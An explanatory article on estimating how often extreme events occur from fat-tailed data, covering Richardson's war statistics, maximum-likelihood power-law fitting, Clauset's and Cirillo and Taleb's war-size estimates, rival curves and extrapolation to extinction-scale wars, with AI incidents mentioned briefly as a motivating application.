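# Estimating how often extreme AI incidents occur: fat-tailed severity data, war sizes and the observation window

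## Severity, frequency and fat tails

Wars, terrorist attacks, earthquakes and floods vary in size by factors of thousands or millions, and a few events usually cause much of the total damage. Planners therefore care about events that have rarely or never happened, such as a war as deadly as the Second World War or a flood higher than any yet measured. To estimate the yearly chance of such an event, statisticians fit a curve to the sizes of the larger events on record and extend it.

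Counting past events is a poor way to estimate how often the most extreme ones occur. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist attack. A count over the years 1968 to 2007 gives one attack of that size in forty years, but the same count in August 2001 would have given none. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, removed the attack from a database of 13,274 deadly events and fitted several curves to the large events that remained. They estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack that size during the forty years, so it was not an anomaly given the pattern of smaller attacks.

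The same question applies to AI incidents, events in which an AI system contributed to harm, because most are small and the ones that worry planners would be larger than any so far. But the war record covers centuries, while the AI record covers only years, during which AI use grew quickly. A short record can mislead badly even when it is accurate. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster in 1864 who relies on history alone and so expects no US president to die by violence in office over the next forty years, a period in which assassins killed three.

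### Richardson's two claims about wars

The statistical study of war sizes owes most to Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British meteorologist who compiled a catalogue of what he called deadly quarrels. Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, quotes his definition, "any quarrel which caused death to humans", which includes murders, mutinies and insurrections as well as wars. Richardson listed civil and international wars together because he thought the distinction was often unclear. He recorded each quarrel by its magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths, so a single murder has magnitude 0 and a war that kills a million people has magnitude 6. On this scale, a large uncertainty in the number of deaths changes the magnitude only slightly. For example, estimates of Union army deaths in the American Civil War run from 166,623 to 359,528, or from magnitude 5.2 to 5.6.

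Richardson's first claim concerned severity, the size of a single event. *War size distribution* (González-Val, 2015) reports that Richardson studied wars and homicides from 1820 to 1945 and found that the number of quarrels fell along a straight line as their size rose, with both on logarithmic scales. Such a line indicates a power law, a distribution whose density falls as size to the power −α. Richardson needed two lines, and *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) gives α as about 2.4 from murders up to events with 1,000 dead and about 1.5 above that. The lower exponent means that wars become rarer more slowly as size increases than small quarrels do, so a few wars dominate the total death toll. According to American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002), the two World Wars account for about 60% of all quarrel deaths in Richardson's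 130-year period, including murders.

The second claim was about when wars start. Richardson (1944), in *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, used a list by Quincy Wright to count how many wars began in each year from 1500 to 1931. If wars start independently of one another, with the same small chance at every moment, the yearly count follows the Poisson law, in which the chance of n outbreaks in a year is e^(−λ) × λ^n / n!, where λ is the average number per year. Wright's list has 299 outbreaks in 432 years, so λ is 0.69.

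| Wars beginning in the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | More than 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years observed | 223 | 142 | 48 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Years expected under the Poisson law | 216.2 | 149.7 | 51.8 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The fit is close, and Richardson found no steady trend, with 143 wars beginning in the first half of the period and 156 in the second. But when he grouped the years into blocks of 9, 27 or 54, the counts varied more than chance would explain. For example, 54 wars began in 1824–1877 and only 16 in 1716–1769. Some of this bunching may come from how he counted wars, since he split the largest ones into parts and entered the First World War as five. Still, the constant rate is clearly an approximation, and it fits yearly counts better than counts over longer periods.

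In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) describes the two claims together as a stationary model, meaning that the rules that generate new wars do not change over time. Under this model, a statistician can estimate how often wars occur and how large they are separately, then multiply the answers.

### From sizes to a yearly rate

A power law seldom fits a whole record, so statisticians choose a threshold, x_min, and fit only the events at or above it. Over that range the density, as *Fitting heavy tailed distributions* (2014) writes it, is

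p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) × (x / x_min)^(−α)

The density measures how thickly events cluster around size x. Planners want something slightly different, the exceedance probability: the chance that an event above the threshold reaches size s or more. Integrating the density from s upward gives it, and the integration takes one off the power:

P(X ≥ s) = (s / x_min)^(−(α − 1))

The remaining step is to multiply by the number of events per year above the threshold, written λ(x_min). The product is the exceedance rate, the expected number of events per year of size s or more:

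λ(s) = λ(x_min) × (s / x_min)^(−(α − 1))

Every power-law estimate of how often extreme events occur uses this formula. One divided by λ(s) is the return period, the average wait between events of that size.

Suppose that a war with at least 10,000 deaths begins every four years, a rate of 0.25 per year, and we want the return period for wars with at least 10 million deaths, a thousand times the threshold. With α = 1.5, the rate is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.5), or about 0.032, which gives a return period of about 126 years. With α = 1.7 it is about 500 years, and with α = 2 it is 4,000. A 10% error in the count of wars above the threshold changes the return period by about 10%, while an error of 0.2 in α changes it by a factor of about four, and by more when s is further above the threshold.

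A return period is the average wait between events. Under the Poisson law, the chance of at least one event in T years is 1 − e^(−λ(s)T), so an event with a return period of 126 years has a 0.8% chance of occurring in any one year, about 8% in a decade, and only 63% in 126 years. Historical waits between large wars are at least as irregular as this law predicts. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Those with at least 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average, with a mean absolute deviation of 114 years. A steady Poisson process with the same average would give a deviation of about 68 years. Sparse records from antiquity probably explain part of the excess, because they leave long early gaps and concentrate the known wars in recent centuries.

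According to the formula, a tenfold increase in size should multiply the return period by 10^(α − 1), and the same waits offer a rough check on this. Cirillo and Taleb's average wait is 24 years for conflicts of at least half a million casualties, 93 years for 5 million and 346 years for 50 million, though the 346-year figure is based on very few wars. Each tenfold step multiplies the wait by a little under four, which corresponds to an α of about 1.6.

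### Thin and fat tails

The chance of exceeding a given size falls exponentially or faster in a thin-tailed distribution, but so slowly in a fat-tailed one that very large events, though rare, dominate totals and averages. The imaginary wars above, with α = 1.5, can be compared with an exponential curve that has the same starting threshold and median. Under both curves, half of the wars above 10,000 deaths also exceed 40,000.

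| Deaths, at least | Share of wars, power law | Return period | Share of wars, exponential | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 50% | 8 years | 50% | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 32% | 13 years | 12.5% | 32 years |
| 1 million | 10% | 40 years | 1 in 8.6 billion | 34 billion years |
| 10 million | 3.2% | 126 years | about 1 in 10^100 | about 7 × 10^100 years |

At 100,000 deaths, a size at which a real record would include many wars, the two curves differ by less than a factor of three. At a million, the fat-tailed curve implies a war every generation or two, while the thin-tailed curve implies an average wait longer than the age of the universe. An analyst who chooses a thin-tailed curve out of habit can therefore fit the ordinary events fairly well and still miss the extreme ones completely.

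Clauset illustrates power laws with human height. If Americans' heights followed one but kept their real average of about 1.7 metres, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. About 180 million would be only 17 centimetres tall. Someone measuring these people one by one would record long runs of tiny ones before reaching a giant who sharply raised the average.

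### Infinite means and variances

The mean is infinite when α is 2 or less. With α = 1.53, wars ten times larger are only about 3.4 times rarer. Wars of 100,000 to a million deaths therefore add nearly three times as much to the mean as wars of 10,000 to 100,000, and each further tenfold band adds nearly three times as much as the one before. At α = 2, every band adds the same amount, so the sum still grows without limit. When α exceeds 2, each band adds less than the one before, and the mean is x_min × (α − 1)/(α − 2).

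The variance depends on the squares of the sizes, which grow a hundredfold with each band, so by the same reasoning it is infinite whenever α is 3 or less. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) gives the general rule that the average of x^m is finite only when m is less than α − 1.

Any actual record has a finite average, but this average does not converge to a fixed value as the record grows. With α = 1.5, a record with ten times as many events typically has a largest event about a hundred times as big and an average about ten times as high. The mean severity computed from a short record will therefore usually be reassuringly low compared with the mean from a longer one.

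Exponents between 2 and 3 are less extreme but still cause problems. Clauset and Woodard use 2.4 for terrorist attacks with ten or more deaths. At that value the sample average converges, but slowly. Halving its error takes about eleven times as many observations, instead of the usual four times as many. Textbook standard errors for the mean assume a finite variance, which these distributions lack, so they understate the uncertainty.

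Cirillo and Taleb checked their own data for these symptoms by tracking the largest conflict's share of all casualties. If the mean is finite, that share should shrink towards zero as the record grows. They found no such convergence, most plainly after they scaled each conflict to today's world population. Yet the true mean must be finite, since no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore capped casualties at the world population, then 7.2 billion, and recomputed the mean for the scaled data. The result was 1.9 to 2.9 times the simple average of the record, depending on the threshold. The power law is best read as describing sizes between the threshold and some distant ceiling. The exceedance rate remains usable over that range whether or not the mean is finite, which is a good reason to state extreme risks as rates of exceeding a given size rather than as expected losses.

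### Three notations for one tail

Some papers report the exponent α of the density. Others report the tail index, α − 1, which governs the exceedance probability. A third group works in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima and rare large values, and fits the excess w over the threshold with a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > w) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and the shape parameter ξ sets the fatness of the tail. When w is large, the 1 in the bracket becomes negligible and the curve falls as w to the power −1/ξ. The tail index is therefore 1/ξ, and ξ = 1/(α − 1). If σ equals ξ × x_min, the curve is an exact power law from the threshold up.

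| Exponent α | Tail index α − 1 | Shape ξ | Mean | Variance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53 | 0.53 | 1.89 | infinite | infinite | Clauset, interstate wars |
| 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.50 | infinite | infinite | Cirillo and Taleb, armed conflicts |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite | boundary for the mean |
| 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.71 | finite | infinite | Clauset and Woodard, terrorist attacks |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | finite | infinite | boundary for the variance |
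| 4 | 3 | 0.33 | finite | finite | |

The first two rows use different measures of the tail, so their similar values are easy to confuse. Cirillo and Taleb's ξ of 1.5 is equivalent to an α of 1.67, compared with Clauset's α of 1.53. With the same threshold and the same rate of events above it, events at least a thousand times the threshold are about 2.6 times as frequent under Clauset's exponent as under Cirillo and Taleb's.

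The letter a paper uses for an exponent doesn't reliably show which exponent it means. Cirillo and Taleb write α for 1/ξ, the tail index, which is 0.67. González-Val uses one letter for the power in the density and, a few lines later, for the slope of a line relating each war's rank to its size, although the slope is smaller by one. A reader who mistakes a density exponent of 1.67 for a tail index will understate the rate of events larger than s by a factor of s/x_min, where x_min is the threshold. For an event a thousand times the threshold, the estimate is a thousand times too low.

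## Fitting a power law to war sizes

Return periods are very sensitive to α, so the method of estimating it matters. Many researchers after Richardson fitted a straight line to the data on logarithmic axes and took its slope as the exponent. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) showed that this method can give badly wrong estimates and set out a better one, which Clauset later applied to wars.

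### Why the slope of a line is a poor estimate

To compare methods, Clauset and colleagues simulated 10,000 values from a power law with α = 2.5 and tried to recover the exponent. They sorted the values into a histogram with bars of equal width, plotted it on logarithmic axes and fitted a line by least squares, the usual method. The slope gave an α of 1.39 with a reported standard error of only 0.05, so a researcher could not tell from the output that the estimate was wrong. Using 1.39 instead of 2.5 would overestimate the rate of events at least a thousand times the threshold by a factor of about 2,000.

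Least squares assumes that the points scatter evenly around the line in a bell-shaped pattern, but the points on a logarithmic histogram don't. The bars for the largest events contain one or two events each, so their heights vary a lot by chance, yet they count as much in the fit as bars with thousands of events.

A plot of the share of events above each size is smoother, and fitting a line to it gave a much better estimate, 2.487. But each point on such a plot includes all the larger events, so neighbouring points are correlated and the fit understates the uncertainty. The reported standard error was 0.0003, and the estimate was more than 40 standard errors from the true value.

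Samples from quite different distributions, especially small samples, can look straight on logarithmic axes, so a high r² (the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for) is weak evidence that the data follow a power law.

### The maximum-likelihood formula

Maximum likelihood is a general method that chooses the parameter value under which the observed data would have been most probable. For n events with sizes x_i at or above the threshold, the logarithm of that probability is

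ln L = n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

As α increases, the first term rises and the last one falls. The total peaks where n/(α − 1) equals the sum of the logarithms, which gives

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

Under a power law, the natural logarithm of an event's size divided by the threshold averages 1/(α − 1). The formula computes this average from the data and solves for α. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 deaths and the record contains three wars, with 20,000, 100,000 and 1 million deaths. The logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61, which add up to 7.60, so the estimate of α is 1 + 3/7.60, or about 1.39.

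The standard error of the estimate is approximately (α − 1)/√n. With only three wars it is 0.23, far too large for the estimate to be useful. Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 events above the threshold as a rule of thumb for a reliable estimate. The Second World War is about 2,400 times the threshold in Clauset's data. For an event of that size and α = 1.53, changing α by one standard error multiplies or divides the estimated rate by about 1.8 with 51 events and by about 3.7 with 10.

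The formula treats sizes as continuous, although death counts are whole numbers. Replacing x_min with x_min − ½ makes the formula more accurate when the threshold is small, but the difference is negligible for a threshold of several thousand deaths.

### Choosing the threshold

The formula requires a value for the threshold, x_min. If the threshold is too low, the fit includes smaller events that do not follow the power law, which biases α. If it is too high, the analyst discards useful data and the standard error grows. Many researchers have picked the threshold by eye, at the point where the plot starts to look straight, but two people can easily disagree about where that is.

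Clauset and colleagues recommend trying every observed size as a candidate threshold. For each candidate, the analyst fits α to the events at or above it, then compares the share of those events that exceed each size with the share expected under the fitted power law. The largest difference between the two shares at any size is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The analyst chooses the threshold with the smallest distance.

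They also tested how a wrong threshold affects the estimate of α, using simulated data whose true threshold was 100. The estimate was accurate when they set x_min to 100. It moved away from the true value quickly as they lowered x_min and only slowly as they raised it, so it is safer to set the threshold too high than too low.

The method needs a lot of data to find the threshold precisely. In a deliberately difficult test, it needed about 1,000 events above the threshold to give good results, and no record of wars has close to that many. Clauset and colleagues applied the method to 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measuring each war's size by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries. They estimated a threshold of 2.1 ± 3.5 and an α of 1.7 ± 0.2. For the 70 wars above the threshold, the standard-error formula gives an uncertainty in α of only 0.08, probably because it treats the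 threshold as known.

Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) also criticize the procedure in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*. They point out that it can reject the power law even for data simulated from one, and they propose a simpler rule for choosing the threshold.

### Testing whether a power law is plausible

Any set of sizes has a best-fitting power law, even if the sizes come from a completely different distribution. The last step is therefore to check whether the fit is good enough to be believable, and Clauset and colleagues do this by simulation:

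1. Fit the power law to the real data and record the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
2. Generate a few thousand artificial data sets of the same length. Above the threshold, draw sizes from the fitted power law. Below it, draw at random from the real events.
3. Fit each artificial data set from scratch, with its own threshold and α, and record its distance.
4. Count the share of artificial data sets with a larger distance than the real one. This share is the p-value.

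The refitting in the third step makes the comparison fair, because the real data were also compared with a curve fitted to them.

A low p-value means that data drawn from a true power law would rarely lie as far from the fitted curve as the real data do. Clauset and his co-authors reject the power law when p is 0.1 or less. Researchers usually hope for a low p-value, but here a high one means the data are consistent with a power law. Of 24 data sets from many fields, 17 passed, including wars (p = 0.20) and terrorist attacks (p = 0.68). Earthquakes, forest fires and the fortunes of the richest Americans failed.

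Passing the test is weak evidence when the sample is small. In further simulations, samples of up to about 100 values usually passed even when they came from an exponential or log-normal distribution. So a few dozen large wars can be consistent with both a power law and several other distributions.

### Interstate wars since 1823

Clauset used the interstate wars in Correlates of War, an academic database that defines an interstate war as sustained fighting between the armed forces of two or more states with at least 1,000 battle deaths. His sample has 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Several had the minimum of 1,000 deaths, and the largest, the Second World War, had 16,634,907. He left out civil wars, which are about three times as numerous, because they have different causes and fewer of them become very large.

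The best threshold was 7,061 battle deaths. The power law fitted to the 51 wars above it has an α of 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07 and a p-value of 0.78. Below the threshold, the distribution is slightly more curved than a power law, which may mean that smaller wars arise somewhat differently.

Nils Lid Hjort, a statistician at the University of Oslo, fitted a more flexible curve to the same 51 wars. An extra parameter lets the curve's tail bend away from a power law, and when that parameter is zero the curve is an exact power law. The estimate was 0.07, not significantly different from zero, so there is no reason in these data to prefer the more complicated curve. With only 51 wars, however, the test would detect only a fairly strong bend.

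The estimate of α also does not depend heavily on the Second World War. The logarithms of the 51 war sizes relative to the threshold add up to about 97, of which the Second World War contributes 7.8. If its true number of battle deaths were twice the recorded figure, α would be only about 0.004 lower. Removing the war while keeping the same threshold raises α to about 1.56.

The figure of ±0.07 is one standard error, although Hjort presents it as a 95% interval. A 95% interval based on it would run from about 1.39 to 1.67. Even that is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the threshold of 7,061 were certain. Bootstrapping allows for uncertainty in the threshold. An analyst draws 95 wars at random from the record, with repeats allowed, redoes the whole fit, and repeats both steps many times. Clauset's bootstrapped interval is 1.37 to 1.76, which extends much further on the high side,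 towards thinner tails.

### When wars begin

Estimating a return period also requires the rate at which new wars begin. In Clauset's data, a new interstate war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps ranged from 0 to 18 years. If the chance of a new war is the same every year, the gaps should follow a geometric distribution, in which each gap length is less common than the one a year shorter by a fixed proportion. Clauset tested the fit with the same kind of simulation and got a p-value of 0.13, just above the level at which he would have rejected the geometric distribution.

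The data therefore don't rule out a constant rate, though they support it less strongly than they support the power law. Hjort found that the gaps fit slightly better if the rate varies, with a standard deviation of more than a third of its average. Cirillo and Taleb could not reject a constant rate in their own data on conflicts since 1500. Researchers separately dispute whether a constant rate still applies to the "long peace" since 1945.

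The timing of conflicts between the same two countries looks quite different. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, collected 2,369 intervals from 1816 to 2014, each running from the end of one conflict between two states to the start of their next. The intervals follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.3 between 250 days and 20,000 days (about 55 years). Many pairs fight again soon, while others stay at peace for decades.

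This is compatible with Clauset's result. Most of these conflicts were threats, shows of force or clashes that fell short of war. Also, when many separate sequences of events are combined, the result can look random even if the events in each sequence are clustered. A constant rate may therefore be adequate for the world as a whole but poorly predict whether two particular states will fight next year.

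### Two thousand years of conflicts

Cirillo and Taleb used a much longer and rougher record. Its 565 events run from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60–61 to the war against Islamic State, which was still going on in 2015, and include civil wars and mass killings by the governments of Stalin and Mao. The death counts cover civilians as well as soldiers, and the sources are inconsistent about indirect deaths. The figure for the siege of Jerusalem includes famine deaths, for example, while the figures for some other wars include only direct military deaths.

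They chose a threshold using plots rather than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. One plot shows the mean excess, the average amount by which events above a given size exceed it. The mean excess is constant for an exponential distribution and rises in a straight line with size for a power law. Their threshold of 25,000 casualties leaves 331 conflicts, and they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. The standard error of their ξ is 0.12, so the equivalent α of 1.67 has a standard error of about 0.05.

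| | Clauset | Cirillo and Taleb |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1823–2003 | AD 1–2015 |
| Events | 95 interstate wars | 565 interstate and civil wars and mass killings |
| Deaths counted | Battle deaths | Soldiers and civilians, sometimes with famine |
| Smallest event included | 1,000 deaths | 3,000 deaths |
| Second World War | 16.6 million | 73 million |
| Threshold for the tail | 7,061 | 25,000 |
| Events above the threshold | 51 | 331 |
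| α, with standard error | 1.53 ± 0.07 | 1.67 ± 0.05 |

The two exponents differ by 0.14, a gap that sampling error alone could produce. The similar tails from such different records are somewhat reassuring, but the records are not independent, since both include the World Wars.

The two fitted curves also have different shapes near the threshold. Clauset's is a power law from 7,061 deaths upwards. Cirillo and Taleb's falls more gently at first and approaches a power law only for much larger conflicts, because its scale parameter σ is about 90,600. It would be an exact power law from 25,000 deaths upwards if σ were 37,500. As a result, a conflict above 25,000 deaths is about 1.8 times as likely to become extremely large as it would be under a pure power law with the same exponent and threshold.

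Many of the death counts are very uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million, and the middle figure of 13 million could be ten times too high. Historians long relied on a fall in the population recorded by the tax census, but the rebellion may just have left fewer officials to count people.

Cirillo and Taleb tested how much such problems affect ξ. They replaced each conflict's death count with a random value between the lowest and highest historical estimates, and ξ barely changed. To imitate missing conflicts, they created 100,000 versions of the data, each missing up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold. ξ stayed above 1, which corresponds to an α below 2, in more than 99% of these versions. The exceptions were mostly versions without several of the largest conflicts, such as the World Wars. They also resampled the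 data 100,000 times with repeats allowed, and ξ fell to 1 or below in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

These tests are strong evidence that the tail of the recorded data is very fat. They are less informative about errors that all run in the same direction. If ancient chroniclers exaggerated the biggest wars more than the small ones, every resample would contain the same exaggeration. An α just below 2 would also satisfy the test, but it would give much longer return periods than an α of 1.67.

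A further problem is deciding what counts as one conflict. Historians group decades of separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions or the Hundred Years' War, and recording each as a single entry creates a few enormous events that may never have been single conflicts. A later version of the study, a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), splits conflicts longer than 25 years into two or more shorter ones. But the 25-year limit is arbitrary, as Cirillo and Taleb concede when they ask why it should not be 17.

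### How often a war as deadly as the Second World War occurs

Clauset's numbers are enough for a full estimate. His record has 51 wars above the threshold in 181 years, or 0.28 per year. The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, was about 2,356 times the threshold. The exceedance rate is therefore

λ(16.6 million) = 0.28 × 2,356^(−(α − 1))

With α = 1.53, about one in 61 of the wars above the threshold reaches this size, and the return period is about 220 years. The table repeats the calculation for the two ends of the 95% interval.

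| α | Share of wars above 7,061 that reach 16.6 million | Return period | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 1 in 18 | about 60 years | 80% |
| 1.53 | 1 in 61 | about 220 years | 37% |
| 1.76 | 1 in 365 | about 1,300 years | 7% |

The ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 20, and that range reflects only the uncertainty about α. It assumes that war sizes follow a power law and that the rate of wars has not changed. Estimating the rate of wars above the threshold adds much less uncertainty. With 51 events, the standard error is about 14%, which shifts the return period by about 30 years in either direction.

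The 51 wars include the Second World War, so the estimate of how often such a war occurs depends partly on that war. Excluding it when fitting the exponent and counting the wars raises the return period to about 280 years. This change is small compared with the width of the interval, and a careful analyst with only the remaining wars would still have regarded a war of that size as a realistic possibility.

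Clauset gives a somewhat higher risk, a 43% chance per century of at least one war this large, or about one every 161 years. Averaging over many possible values of α is one reason an estimate can be higher than the simple calculation. Suppose that α is equally likely to be 1.43 or 1.63, which average to 1.53. The rate is one war per 100 years at 1.43 and one per 470 years at 1.63. The average of the two rates is one per 165 years, which is more frequent than the one per 220 years at α = 1.53. Lowering α by 0.1 increases the rate more than raising it by 0.1 reduces it, so uncertainty about α raises the average rate.

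The chance per century also rises, but by less, because it can't exceed 100%. In the same example, it is 63% if α is 1.43 and 19% if α is 1.63. The average is 41%, compared with 37% for the single value of 1.53 and 45% for a constant rate of one war per 165 years. The same effect could explain why Clauset's two figures, one war per 161 years and a 43% chance per century, don't quite match, since a constant rate of one war per 161 years would give a 46% chance.

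However, averaging over α may not fully explain his figures. Clauset describes fitting a large set of models to resampled data, but his main simulation draws each new war's size at random from the 95 sizes on record. Only one of those is as large as the Second World War, so each new war has a 1 in 95 chance of matching it. With a new war every 1.91 years, that also gives about 43% per century. This estimate does not depend on α. It effectively counts one such war in 181 years, and the simulation cannot produce a war larger than any on record.

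The answer also depends on which deaths are counted. On Cirillo and Taleb's scale, the Second World War killed 73 million people, and their curve gives about a 1 in 114 chance that a conflict above 25,000 casualties becomes that deadly. Spreading their 331 conflicts evenly over 2,015 years gives 0.16 conflicts per year and a return period of about 700 years for one that deadly. That is probably too long, because many ancient conflicts are missing from the record, so the true rate of conflicts must be higher.

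## Rival curves and extrapolation beyond the largest war

Clauset's 51 large wars passed the goodness-of-fit test for a power law, but other curves can fit a sample this small just as well. Those curves give very different estimates of how often wars larger than any on record would occur.

### The log-normal alternative

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Sizes tend to be log-normal when many independent influences multiply together. On logarithmic axes, the exceedance curve of a log-normal bends downwards, unlike the straight line of a power law. If the log-normal is wide, the bend is so gradual that a stretch of a few factors of ten looks almost straight.

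The Vuong test compares two such curves. For each war above the threshold, the analyst subtracts the log density under the rival from the log density under the power law. The test statistic Z is the sum of these differences divided by their standard deviation times √n, where n is the number of wars above the threshold. If the two curves are equally close to the truth, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value between about −2 and 2 doesn't favour either curve.

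In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel nearly reproduced Clauset's fit and then used this test to compare the power law with the log-normal. The result, Z = −0.33, favoured the log-normal by a negligible amount. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman had also found no reason to prefer the power law for their older list of wars.

Z was only 1.6 against the exponential curve, which is surprising because an exponential makes the World Wars practically impossible. The value is probably low because the Vuong test scales the summed difference between the curves by its standard deviation. If two wars accounted for the whole difference, they would raise both, and Z would be about 1.4 however large the difference was. The test therefore gives little weight to evidence from a few extreme events, and most of the evidence about the far tail in war data comes from such events.

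### Fitting the whole record

In a second comparison, Spagat and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and ln L is the log-likelihood. Lower scores are better. Of the many curves they tried, the generalised gamma scored best, with 2,140. It is a flexible family that includes the exponential and, as a limiting case, the log-normal. The power law came eleventh with 2,174 and the log-normal thirteenth with 2,188. The 34-point gap between the generalised gamma and the power law is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 24 million after the penalty for extra parameters. The researchers follow a rule of thumb under which they dismiss any curve more than 14 points behind the best.

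However, this comparison covers every interstate war in the data, down to those with 1,000 battle deaths, whereas the Vuong test covers only the tail, the only part that Clauset's power law describes. When Spagat and colleagues dropped ten wars recorded at exactly 1,000 deaths, the power law's deficit shrank from 34 points to a little over 18. Much of the gap therefore came from the smallest wars.

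The generalised gamma's good score is also weak evidence about giant wars. Nearly half the wars in Clauset's sample are below his threshold, and they affect a curve fitted to the whole record about as much as the large ones do. Such a curve can score well by fitting typical wars closely, even if its tail is wrong.

The result also depends on the data set. Project Mars lists conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and includes many states that Correlates of War leaves out because Britain and France did not recognise them. Here the power law trailed the best curve by only 4.2 points with low death estimates and 7.6 with high ones, so it remained plausible. The Vuong test again failed to distinguish it from the log-normal (Z = 0.16 and 0.38). The finding that neither curve fits the tail clearly better is therefore more robust, and it matters more for estimates of extreme wars.

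### How the curves separate

The table shows the consequences of this tie by comparing Clauset's power law with an illustrative log-normal above 7,061 deaths, the only range that matters here. The full log-normal has a median of about 48 deaths, and the natural logarithm of size has a standard deviation of 4.

| Battle deaths, at least | Share of large wars, power law | Share of large wars, log-normal |
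|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 4.1 | 1 in 3.8 |
| 1 million | 1 in 14 | 1 in 16 |
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 1 in 61 | 1 in 149 |
| 100 million | 1 in 160 | 1 in 770 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 540 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 96,000 |

Among 51 wars, the power law predicts 12.5 with at least 100,000 deaths and the log-normal predicts 13.5. For at least a million deaths, the predictions are 3.7 and 3.1. These differences are too small to distinguish the curves in a record of this length. The power law predicts 0.8 wars at least as large as the Second World War and the log-normal predicts 0.3, so the one that occurred is unsurprising under either. But at a billion deaths the estimates differ by a factor of 16, and at 8 billion by a factor of 60.

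The two curves disagree more the further they are extrapolated beyond the data. Their return periods for a war the size of the Second World War differ by a factor of about 2.4, much less than the factor of 20 that came from uncertainty about α. For a war a hundred times larger, the choice of curve matters far more. Spagat and colleagues conclude that predictions for such wars depend mainly on the power-law assumption itself. They accept the power law as a convenient description of how heavy the tail is within the range of the data.

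### From the Second World War to extinction

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller extrapolated further than most. He argued that war is not in decline and that people underestimate how far a war can escalate. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), an article from his university, quotes him as saying "We really don't get how big a threat war is". His fitted power law gives any new war a 1 in 200 chance of causing about 30 million battle deaths, twice as many as the Second World War. It gives a 3 in 10,000 chance of 8 billion deaths, roughly the number of people alive.

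With one new war every two years, these chances add up over the 77 years to 2100 to about 18% for the first kind of war and 1.2% for the second. Battle deaths exclude civilians, so a war could kill everyone with far fewer than 8 billion battle deaths. Doubling the 3 in 10,000 chance is a crude allowance for this. War may also have become rarer since 1945. If there is a 65% chance that wars now begin 80% less often and are half as likely to reach extinction, the risk with both adjustments is 0.95% over 77 years, or 0.0124% per year.

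Both of Braumoeller's figures come from the same line, and together they imply that about one in 17 wars that reach 30 million battle deaths would go on to reach 8 billion. There are no data to test that extrapolation. An extinction-level war would kill about 100 times as many people as the Second World War, or 30 times as many relative to world population. A power law was plausible in each of seven published fits to battle deaths, but only two of them included other curves.

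A power law must also fail at some size. With an α of 1.5, a war that has killed 800 million people has a 32% chance of reaching 8 billion deaths, and a war that has killed 8 billion has the same chance of reaching 80 billion. Since the second is impossible, the true curve must fall below the power law at or before the size of the world population, but we can't tell from this limit how much earlier.

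Politics and logistics might bend the curve well before that point. As a war draws in more of the population, public pressure to end it grows. Alliances, fronts and supply lines become harder to manage, and the number of states that could join is limited. Armies would probably stop fighting long before 90% of people were dead, and they would have little reason to attack remote farms in countries that take no part.

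The main argument against a low ceiling on war deaths is that weapons have become more destructive. Nineteenth-century armies couldn't have threatened humanity even in their worst wars. The Paraguayan War of 1864–70 killed about 5% of the combined population of the four countries involved, but it could not have spread across the world. Nuclear and biological weapons have raised that limit, and autonomous weapons may raise it further. This is a good reason not to treat the largest past war as a maximum, but a weaker reason to trust the power law's estimate, because even if a war could kill billions, such wars may not occur at the rate extrapolated from smaller ones.

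### Yearly deaths and a risk of zero

Another approach models the worst years instead of whole wars. This makes some sense, because a war that killed 8 billion people over a century would not cause extinction if births continued. World population grew by nearly 5% from 1939 to 1945 despite the Second World War.

Correlates of War has yearly figures for combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014. In the worst tenth of years, these deaths exceeded 0.0153% of world population, and in the worst year they reached 0.150%. If combatants make up half of all war deaths, extinction would mean combatant deaths equal to 50% of world population, about 330 times the share in the worst year.

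A power law fitted to that worst tenth gives an extinction risk of 0.0122% per year, almost identical to the figure calculated for whole wars. A generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the same years gives a risk of zero. The two curves fit almost equally well, with r² values of 99.7% and 99.8%.

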